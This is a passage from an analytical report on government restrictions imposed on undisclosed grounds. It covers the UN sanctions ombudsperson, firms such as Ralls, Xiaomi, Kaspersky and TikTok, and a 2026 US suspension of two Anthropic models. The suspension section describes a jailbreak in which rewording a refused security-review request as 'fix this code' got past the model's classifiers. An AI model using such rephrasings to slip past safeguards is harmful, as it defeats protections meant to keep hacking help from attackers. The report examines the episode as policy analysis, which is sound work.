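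A more radical objection is that the office makes secret intelligence acceptable. According to Lang, Gavin Sullivan, co-author of the earlier report *Blacklisted*, thinks the ombudsperson helps to stabilise an illegitimate system. On this view, legal challenges might have brought down the sanctions if the Council hadn't added a reviewer, and her flexible standard lets her approve intelligence that a court would reject. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, a former ombudsperson, partly supports this. He told Lang that if judges applied their normal standards, any review would end with the listing being removed.

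Lang accepts that the office stabilised the list but doubts that it would otherwise have collapsed, because thirteen other UN sanctions regimes carried on without a comparable reviewer. Excluding intelligence might also have ended the office, since few governments would have cooperated with it. Sullivan's argument is mainly about whether the sanctions are morally justified. As evidence about their legitimacy, it supports the view that the office worked, because a reviewer can only stabilise a disputed system if people accept her judgments.

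### A reviewer on short contracts

The office has little formal independence. The ombudsperson works as a consultant to the UN on contracts of one to twelve months, with no pension, health insurance or sick leave. Her staff belong to the department that serves the Security Council, whose decisions she reviews. The committee's members must all agree on each new appointment, and Kipfer told Lang that some of them want to keep the position as weak as possible.

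So far, the people in the job have made up for much of this. The first three ombudspersons were former criminal judges and approached the job as judges. The United States had wanted someone from a counter-terrorism agency, but EU states insisted on a judge. A different appointment could have made the office much more deferential under the same rules.

The weak arrangements have also interrupted the Ombudsperson's work. After Catherine Marchi-Uhel resigned in August 2017, the post stayed vacant until July 2018, so nobody could decide petitions. One petitioner who eventually won spent an extra seven and a half months under sanctions as a result.

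In June 2024 the Council extended the office's mandate by three years, to 17 June 2027. The United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2024) announced that Malanjum would stay until February 2027. The renewal brought the redacted reports for petitioners and wider sharing with governments, but it did not fix the structural problems. Malanjum complained that the office still lacked full autonomy, and warned governments not to try to "influence or coax" him towards a particular result. He also suggested publishing redacted reports on people who had been cleared, but acknowledged that governments might then share less intelligence with him.

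The following year was worse, as a shortage of UN money prevented the Ombudsperson from interviewing a petitioner on time and the committee had to grant an exceptional two-month extension. On 4 March 2025 he submitted his resignation, effective 1 October, more than a year before his term was due to end. Security Council Report (2026), a research organisation that follows the Council, noted in August 2026 that Council members had still not agreed on who would chair their sanctions committees that year.

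### Why other sanctions lists have no ombudsperson

People on most other UN lists can only apply through the Focal Point, an office that mainly passed messages between them and governments when Lang studied it. The Council strengthened the Focal Point's procedures in July 2024 but did not create another ombudsperson. Some of the resistance to creating one concerns the people on those lists. A former US diplomat told Lang that it would be politically impossible to give a North Korean general in charge of ballistic missiles a right to independent review.

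Lang argues more broadly that the Council accepts a reviewer only when it has to. Kadi's lawsuits threatened the al-Qaeda list directly, so the Council gave those on it an ombudsperson. The other lists never faced the same sustained pressure from courts, even when similar people were on them. If the governments behind a training halt behaved the same way, they would offer independent review of their evidence only after courts or other states had begun to threaten compliance with the halt.

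## How do companies respond to security restrictions with undisclosed grounds?

Companies have more options than people on the al-Qaeda list, who could do little except petition or sue. Since 2012, several companies facing US security restrictions whose grounds the government partly or wholly withheld have sued for the evidence, opened their software to inspection, reorganised their ownership or looked for ways round the restriction. None of these restrictions stopped an AI training run, and all came from a national government with power over markets and money. But the companies had good lawyers and a lot to lose, as a developer facing a halt would.

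### Suing for the evidence

In March 2012 Ralls Corporation, owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four small American companies to build wind farms in Oregon. One site was near a Navy base that trains drone pilots. Ralls agreed to move that project, according to *CFIUS* (Martin, 2015), but it had not notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies within 90 days and clear the sites within 14. Ralls never saw the information behind the committee's recommendation, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*.

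Ralls sued, and in July 2014 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in its favour in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (Henderson, 2014). The court held that judges could not review the president's decision but could review the procedure that led to it. The government should have told Ralls what it intended to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, though it could keep classified evidence secret. Ralls had met officials and submitted material, but the court objected that the company "never had the opportunity to tailor its submission" to the government's concerns (quoted in Squire Patton Boggs, 2014).

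The government then handed over 3,487 pages and claimed privilege over parts of only two documents, according to Mayer Brown's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* (2014). Much of what it had withheld evidently didn't need to be secret. The disclosure did not change the decision, and the two sides settled in 2015. CFIUS let Ralls sell the development rights to an investor, about three years after an order that had given Ralls 90 days to divest. The law firm Steptoe suspects that the government settled partly to avoid a ruling on whether CFIUS may issue orders without the president.

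Xiaomi, a Chinese smartphone maker, won more in less time. On 14 January 2021 the Pentagon listed it as a "Communist Chinese military company", and Morrison Foerster (2021) notes that Americans would have had to stop buying its shares on 15 March. Xiaomi sued, complaining that it had received no explanation. The Pentagon gave the court only a two-page document, according to Thompson Hine (2021). The document cited Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI, and a state award to its founder. On 12 March the judge blocked the ban, finding the explanation inadequate and the evidence too weak. In May both sides submitted a joint order to end *Xiaomi Corporation v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021), and Xiaomi came off the list.

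Two rulings in August 2026 extended these rights under a successor to that list. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, the unclassified evidence before listing the company. The Pentagon replied that companies might use the warning to hide their ownership or spin off assets. The court wanted specific reasons to expect this of Hesai, which already knew it was under suspicion. It contrasted the case with the lawful seizure of a yacht without notice, since a warned owner could have sailed it away. A model's weights are at least as easy to move, so a judge might allow an immediate pause in training but expect disclosure soon afterwards.

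The other ruling, *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), concerned a drone maker. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defence industry, leaving only the heading. A lower court upheld the finding using reasons it found elsewhere in the file. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back because judges may not supply reasons that the agency did not give. The lower court may now read the secret version, however. DJI lost its due process claim because it had argued only that the listing largely shut it out of its business, when it was still the market leader.

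In June 2026 the Pentagon published a new list that included both companies, and this time it gave reasons. Lawsuits have been more effective at getting the US government to explain its decisions than to reverse them, and Xiaomi succeeded in large part because the government's explanation was weak.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In early 2026, a few months before the June order against its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the American developer Anthropic faced a different restriction. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply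 chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

Under Secretary Emil Michael stated the grounds in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the company had become hostile in the negotiations and in the press. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and told the appeals court that it received the formal determination only on 19 March (Anthropic, 2026). The government later filed the whole record in public, so none of it was classified. The case therefore shows what happens when an issuer withholds its reasons, but not what happens when those reasons rest on secret evidence.

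Because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the first designation in March and ruled it unlawful on 27 August. It found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a hearing. It also found that the memo rested on a basic misunderstanding, because Anthropic cannot reach, change or switch off a Claude model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests every model before use. The government offered no evidence to the contrary.

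The court concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected this mistake if officials had told it their concerns first. The case is a documented example of how hiding the grounds from a developer can make false alarms more likely. But a hearing might not have changed the outcome. In court, the government fell back on arguing that it could no longer trust Anthropic not to hide something in a future model, which a company can hardly disprove with technical facts.

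The D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge to the second designation, was more deferential. In April it refused to suspend the label, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, as MeriTalk reports. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had written the Ralls opinion, dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing among other things that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels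 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, still expected the court to agree to a rehearing, so for now the second designation stands, although the first is unlawful.

The designation restricted Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic itself had nothing to disobey. Before the ban, it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and it continued to brief officials on its next model, Mythos, during its lawsuit. A developer under a training halt would have a harder choice, since it would have to stop its own work while it contested the halt.

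### Opening the code to inspection

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, responded to suspicion by trying to be more transparent. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to remove its products. The department said publicly that the company had ties to Russian officials and that Russian law could force it to help the intelligence services. Newspapers reported that Israeli spies had watched Russian hackers use Kaspersky software to search for American secrets, but the US government never published proof of this. That December Congress also banned federal agencies from using the software.

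Kaspersky began moving customers' data from Russia to Switzerland, and in 2018 it opened a centre in Zurich where governments and business customers could examine its source code and updates. It later opened others around the world. It also filed two lawsuits, which a federal judge dismissed in May 2018. The D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissals that November, holding that Congress had meant to protect government networks, not to punish the company.

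In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to anyone in the United States, and from updating existing copies after 29 September. The company had proposed independent checks on its products, but the department decided these would not remove the risk while Kaspersky remained subject to Russian law. Kaspersky denied any wrongdoing and closed its American business.

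Kaspersky's transparency centres could help show that its current code was clean, but US officials were worried about what Moscow might make the company do in the future. Kaspersky knew this from the public case, but could not resolve the concern without ceasing to be Russian. An AI developer that knew less about the grounds for a halt might spend months addressing the wrong concern. For example, it could invite auditors to confirm that its model cannot help anyone make a virus, when the issuer's secret evidence was about spies stealing the weights.

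### Restructuring under a deadline

TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, offered to store American users' data with the US company Oracle, let Oracle inspect its code, and give the US government power to shut the app down if it broke the agreement. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on the plan. US officials did not believe they could verify compliance, and in April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell the American business or lose access to app stores and hosting companies.

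The government gave the courts classified evidence that TikTok and its lawyers could not see. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025 in *TikTok v. Garland* and said it had relied only on the public record. The Court accepted that Congress could act to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad the Court had not considered the secret evidence.

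The public case was enough because the main facts, such as who owned TikTok, what data it collected and what Chinese law required, were not secret. An issuer of a training halt may have no comparable public evidence, because the danger would lie in what the model can do, and the issuer's best evidence of that might be the test results it was withholding.

After the Court upheld the law, TikTok's conduct closely followed the threat of punishment. App stores and hosts that kept serving the app risked fines of $5,000 per user, or up to $850 billion for 170 million users. TikTok went dark just before the deadline, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. It returned within a day, after Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement, but Apple and Google didn't restore it to their stores until 13 February. ByteDance handed control of the American business to a joint venture in January 2026,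 a year late, and kept a stake of just under 20%.

### Moving away or going round

Some organisations relocate before a restriction applies to them. In 2019 the foundation behind RISC-V, a free standard for designing computer chips, decided to move from the United States to Switzerland because foreign members feared future American trade restrictions. Moving a frontier AI developer's data centres would cost far more than moving a foundation.

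Other companies look for an intermediary to get around the restrictions. The United States put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on a trade blacklist in May 2019 and later cut it off from chips that foreign factories made with American technology. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a chip from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese customer, which denied doing business with Huawei. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the evasion, because the United States had published a criminal indictment of Huawei in 2019, and disclosing more evidence would hardly have changed Huawei's need for the chips.

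### Why vague restrictions spread

Customers, banks and suppliers often do more than a restriction requires. When Hegseth announced the Anthropic designation, he said no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The law he cited allowed only a much narrower exclusion covering certain sensitive computer systems, and government lawyers later conceded that the wider ban had no legal basis. But more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and several law firms had suggested that military contractors reconsider the relationship. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance".

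Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown between April and June, but the judge gave this little weight because the restrictions were already suspended by then. Even so, nobody knows how much Anthropic would have lost. The narrower legal label remains in force. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the industry association CCIA, says the appeals ruling leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk.

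A supplier can have good reason to over-comply even if it thinks an order probably doesn't apply to it. Suppose it earns $1 million a year from a developer and sees a 1% chance that continuing to supply it would break a vague order, with a fine of $500 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so the supplier ends the relationship. If clearer instructions reduced the chance to 0.1%, the expected loss would be $500,000 and the supplier would continue. The issuer could reduce the uncertainty by defining the order's scope precisely, without disclosing any evidence.

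Many banks now respond to the risk of sanctions penalties by "de-risking", which means dropping whole groups of customers instead of judging each one. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for breaking US sanctions. In a 2015 World Bank survey, 75% of large international banks said they were cutting back on correspondent banking, the accounts through which they handle payments for foreign banks. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) found that the number of correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (Eckert, Guinane and Hall, 2017) found that two-thirds of American charities working abroad also had trouble with their banks.

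Sanctions can also reduce trade in products they don't cover. *Friendly Fire* (Crozet and Hinz, 2020) studied the sanctions that Western countries and Russia imposed on each other from 2014. Most of the exports that Western countries lost were products that Russia had not embargoed, and data on French companies suggested that disruption to trade finance was an important cause.

These studies show that companies with little to gain from a relationship will give it up when the penalty is large and it is unclear what the restriction covers. They don't isolate the effect of secrecy, because banks also drop customers who bring in little profit, and sanctions on Russia had public grounds. Undisclosed evidence can make it unclear what a training halt covers. If an issuer pauses all runs that use a dangerous technique but considers the technique too hazardous to describe, cloud companies and lenders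 can't tell which developers the order covers, so they might abandon harmless projects too. An issuer that cares only about stopping dangerous runs may welcome this at first, but the companies and governments that bear the loss would have a new grievance against it.

### Fear of penalties and acceptance

These companies showed little sign of accepting the findings against them. Their responses depended mostly on who controlled something they needed, such as access to American investors, app stores or advanced chips. They were also more willing to fight in court when a court could grant them relief. Xiaomi won an injunction within two months, which gave it a reason to keep its dispute inside the legal system.

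The evidence from ordinary regulation is more mixed. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, surveyed 233 American companies. Of these, 89% could recall a penalty against another firm, and 63% had taken some compliance step after hearing of one. The researchers thought such news often served as a reminder to firms that already meant to obey, and reassured them that cheating competitors would be caught. Acceptance also depends on how regulators treat companies. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1994) found that Australian nursing homes complied better after inspections in which managers felt that the inspectors trusted them.

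But those companies worked under published rules and met their inspectors regularly. The issuer of a first training halt based on undisclosed evidence could rely on neither. Reassurance about competitors might still work, because a developer loses less by stopping if it can verify that its rivals have stopped too.

The earlier compliance model suggests why disclosure alone would do little to persuade a purely commercial developer. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100, of which the company would bear only 10, and a halt would cost the company 80. Even with perfect evidence, the company would comply only if it faced a penalty of at least 70. If it put the chance of danger at 0.25, the necessary penalty would be 77.5, so withholding the evidence adds only 7.5. For a government that counts the whole loss, the same doubt raises the necessary penalty from nothing to 55. Secrecy therefore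 raises the necessary penalty most for those who care about the danger, including any developer whose managers fear a catastrophe and not just a fine.

### Would a company obey an international body?

European companies' withdrawal from Iran suggests that formal authority matters less than control of money. After the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, the European Union forbade its companies to comply with them. The French oil company Total left Iran anyway, explaining that American banks were involved in more than 90% of its financing. Given opposite orders by two authorities, Total followed the one that could do it more harm. The grounds for the sanctions were public, so this case is evidence about power rather than secrecy.

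An international issuer with no control over banks, chips or electricity would at best be in the EU's position. A developer would obey its order mainly if the developer's own government made the order national law, or if the governments that control chip supplies enforced it from outside. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China would do most of this enforcement, and a company in either country would have good reason to lobby for a veto before it considered obeying the agency.

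A developer might stop without being forced if its engineers have already seen, in its own model, the ability that worries the issuer. It would then know, without any disclosure, that the danger is real, and it may fear liability, or the disaster itself, if it carries on. Other developers bound by the same order would have no such evidence, so they would be the hardest to persuade and would need the clearest statement of what the order covers.

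## What happened when the US suspended two AI models without detailing its reasons?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two AI models it had released three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, as Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026). The order restricted the use of finished models by a company within the government's own jurisdiction and left Anthropic free to train new ones, so it was not a training halt. But officials did act against a developer because of what its models could do, and they withheld much of their evidence.

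### From release to shutdown

The two models were the same system with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer of these protections, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend important software. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had notified the government several times of the planned release and that the government did not object.

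Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already strained. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the 111 that the administration had approved to use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

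That week, Amazon researchers testing Fable found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's warning was more credible because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a false alarm. But according to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

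The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem. The agency replied that it believed users could remove Fable's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026).

Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that officials called at 1 pm, gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not elaborate. Anthropic left the models running. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 pm both models were offline.

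Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too. This went further than the letter required, but it was what the government wanted. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick to say the order effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick answered that this was the goal, a US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Lutnick presumably wrote the order more narrowly because export law gave him power over foreigners' access but not Americans'.

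### Who received which evidence

| Date | Information | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 June | Amazon's report on the jailbreak | The US government and Anthropic |
| 12 June | A telephone warning, a letter and some spoken evidence | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Anthropic's summary of the order and the jailbreak | The public |
| By 13 June | Amazon's report | An outside expert chosen by Anthropic |
| 13 June | The administration's account of its talks with Anthropic | The public |
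| By 15 June | The outside expert's description of Amazon's report | The public |
| 30 June | Anthropic's tests of other models | The public |

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes from a copy of Lutnick's letter, in which he gave as his reason the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. He did not explain how they would do so. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The company had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

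Anthropic therefore knew more than many developers would under a secret training halt, but mainly because the warning came from a business partner. If it had come from a spy or a rival, the company might have had only the telephone call and the letter. It may also have learned more in private over the next two weeks, when it reviewed the evidence with officials. Neither the NSA's review nor the government's own tests appear to have been made public.

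The fullest public description of the Amazon report came from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic had shown her the report and asked for her opinion. She explained in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave the models software with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

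Moussouris thought this was ordinary defensive work that any capable model should do, and that Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at repairing software. In an interview with The Atlantic, quoted by Willison (2026), she said Anthropic was not paying her. Her description gave outsiders something concrete to discuss, but she was not an independent reviewer of the government's evidence, since Anthropic chose her and nothing suggests that she saw the NSA's work. Officials were also not inclined to accept her verdict. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration regarded a cybersecurity expert enlisted by Anthropic, apparently Moussouris, as a "radical Democrat".

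### The government's case for speed and secrecy

The argument for acting quickly was that Fable was already publicly available. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past its safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. A long consultation would have left the model available to any hostile agency that had found the same method. The European Court of Justice accepted a similar argument about asset freezes, allowing governments to freeze assets first and explain afterwards.

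David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote on X that the government had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after he declined (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

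Officials said much less about why the evidence had to stay secret. Part of the reason is that this kind of order is normally secret. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, and does not publish them. Officials may never have decided separately that this evidence was too sensitive to release.

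Officials also had a plausible security reason for withholding the details, since publishing a working jailbreak before Anthropic had fixed it could have helped hackers. But that can't explain why they told Anthropic so little, since Anthropic had to make the fix. The reason was also much weaker by 15 June, because Moussouris had already made the three-word request public. If the NSA had found a more powerful method, officials would still have had good reason to hide it.

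The order's defenders can point to what was already known about the models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the public record of the models' reported offensive abilities supported a finding of risk from foreign military intelligence. But the firm found no precedent for using that risk to justify a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world. The public record described what Mythos could do without safeguards, but outsiders still could not check whether the jailbreak gave Fable's users the same abilities.

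In July, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler defended the decision before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When pressed for details, he said that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for assessing models. He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review, because this type of letter does not require one.

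### Was it a false alarm?

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this order did not meet that standard. On technical grounds, it objected that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new.

Anthropic published its supporting tests on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws as Fable had. In one case, Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, removing Fable did not deprive attackers of any ability shown in the Amazon report. The results come from the company that the order restricted, but outsiders could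 test the other models themselves.

The government and Anthropic agreed that the researchers had got past a safeguard, but they disagreed about how much this mattered. The government believed the bypass could give the public access to a powerful hacking tool. Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it thought the researchers had only got into that margin. It had warned at launch that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, so it did not think one minor example justified a recall. An official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

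Publishing the Amazon report would not have settled that argument, because there was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should act. (Anthropic later proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.) Disclosing the NSA's findings might have. If the agency had reached Mythos's most dangerous abilities through Fable, it could have ended the dispute that weekend by showing a few Anthropic engineers how it had done so. If it had only repeated Amazon's work, disclosure would have made the order harder to defend. The available evidence leans towards a false alarm about this particular jailbreak, but it does not rule out that officials knew of a worse one.

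Suspicion of the government's motives made its word less persuasive. Just Security noted speculation that officials were singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply chain risk. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated to the suspension. Anyone who doubted that would expect more false alarms from the government.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked for the government's evidence in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Their twelve questions covered the factual basis for the order, the technical evaluations behind it, whether other models had the same ability, and what would lead the department to lift the restriction. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session if necessary.

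The public was less troubled. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, while the models were offline. Of these, 30% trusted the government more to judge whether the model was safe, and 14% trusted Anthropic more. The other 56%, a week into the suspension, did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. In disputes over AI safety generally, 49% wanted the government to have the final say and 15% wanted the companies to have it. The government evidently did not need to publish its evidence to be trusted more than Anthropic, although most respondents knew too little to judge the dispute.

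### Why Anthropic obeyed

The events of 12 June allow a rough comparison between the effects of explanation and threat. Anthropic did not act on the telephone demand, but it acted within five hours of the letter, which the company said contained no specific details. The letter added a legal obligation and a warning of "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic published its objections the same night, so its opinion of the danger had not changed. The letter had therefore raised s in the compliance condition without raising q.

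Anthropic may have had reasons to comply besides fear of punishment. It described the letter as a "legal directive", and a company may obey a formal order out of respect for the law even if it would refuse the same request by telephone. Anthropic also had unusual reasons to avoid a dispute, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and was already suing the government over the Pentagon's designation.

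Anthropic did not challenge the export order in court, even though some lawyers thought it was vulnerable. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because export rules did not clearly cover people who use a model over the internet. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A lawsuit might have taken months, while officials could restore access as soon as they were satisfied.

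Compliance was also easy to verify, because anyone with an account could see that Fable was no longer available. A developer that secretly continued a training run would be much harder to catch. A foreign developer would have had less reason to stop, because Lutnick could not have prosecuted it as easily.

### What the suspension cost

Fable was offline for more than 18 days, and Mythos for about two weeks before selected US organisations were allowed to use it again. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but the company's other models kept working, so most customers lost a better model but could still use AI. Neither side appears to have published a total for the losses.

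Some customers depended heavily on the new model. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose software developers work in Canada, sued the Commerce Department on 23 June. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That is a litigant's description, but Legion was in a difficult position because it had received no notice and had no part in the negotiations. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that many contracts offered credits for short outages and a right to cancel after long ones, but did not provide for a suspension of intermediate length like this one.

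Security specialists lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers could. More than 80 of them signed an open letter asking the government to lift the export controls, arguing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" (IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

The negotiations also took considerable time and effort. Senior Anthropic engineers flew to Washington within two days, and the talks eventually involved the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the NSA, the national cyber director and the White House science office. One source told Axios that the talks took scores of meetings and involved far more agencies than a single technical problem would normally require.

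Other developers became more cautious. The day after the shutdown, one person told Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." At the government's request, OpenAI first released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to approved customers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites reports that other leading developers had agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

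An openly justified order would have imposed most of these costs too. A customer in Canada loses the same service whether or not the government publishes its evidence. Secrecy probably added to the time Anthropic spent working out what officials wanted, and to the uncertainty for developers who could not tell whether their models were next. Just Security argued that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by describing the threat, the steps needed to remove it, and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness. But Anthropic also had to train and test a new safeguard, so full disclosure on the first day would not have saved all 18 days.

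### How the order ended

By 16 June, talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many security experts replied that no such safeguards existed. Hurt feelings made agreement harder. "They screwed us", an administration official said of Anthropic, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested to Axios that a change of attitude might be enough if the company could not make its models impossible to jailbreak. Researchers who work on procedural justice mostly study whether authorities treat people with respect, but here the authority also felt disrespected.

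Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA rejected the company's first changes and prompted further fixes. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since testers can consider a safeguard strong and still want a known gap closed.

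Lutnick reopened access in stages. On 26 June, citing "significant progress", he allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Perez sees some merit in this gradual reopening, which depended on evidence that the risk had fallen, because most laws on stopping AI systems barely cover how to restart them.

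Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, and Moussouris later criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way. Anthropic made this fix by putting a filter in front of a finished model, without changing the model itself. If an issuer halted training because of an ability the model was acquiring, the developer might have no comparable fix to offer, and the halt could last much longer than the suspension did.

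In return for the withdrawal of the controls, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane observes that Lutnick set no criteria for reinstating them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

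The executive order of 2 June had left such reviews voluntary. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the government had "tools" at its disposal to limit the spread of their models.

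## Do scientists believe danger claims they cannot check?

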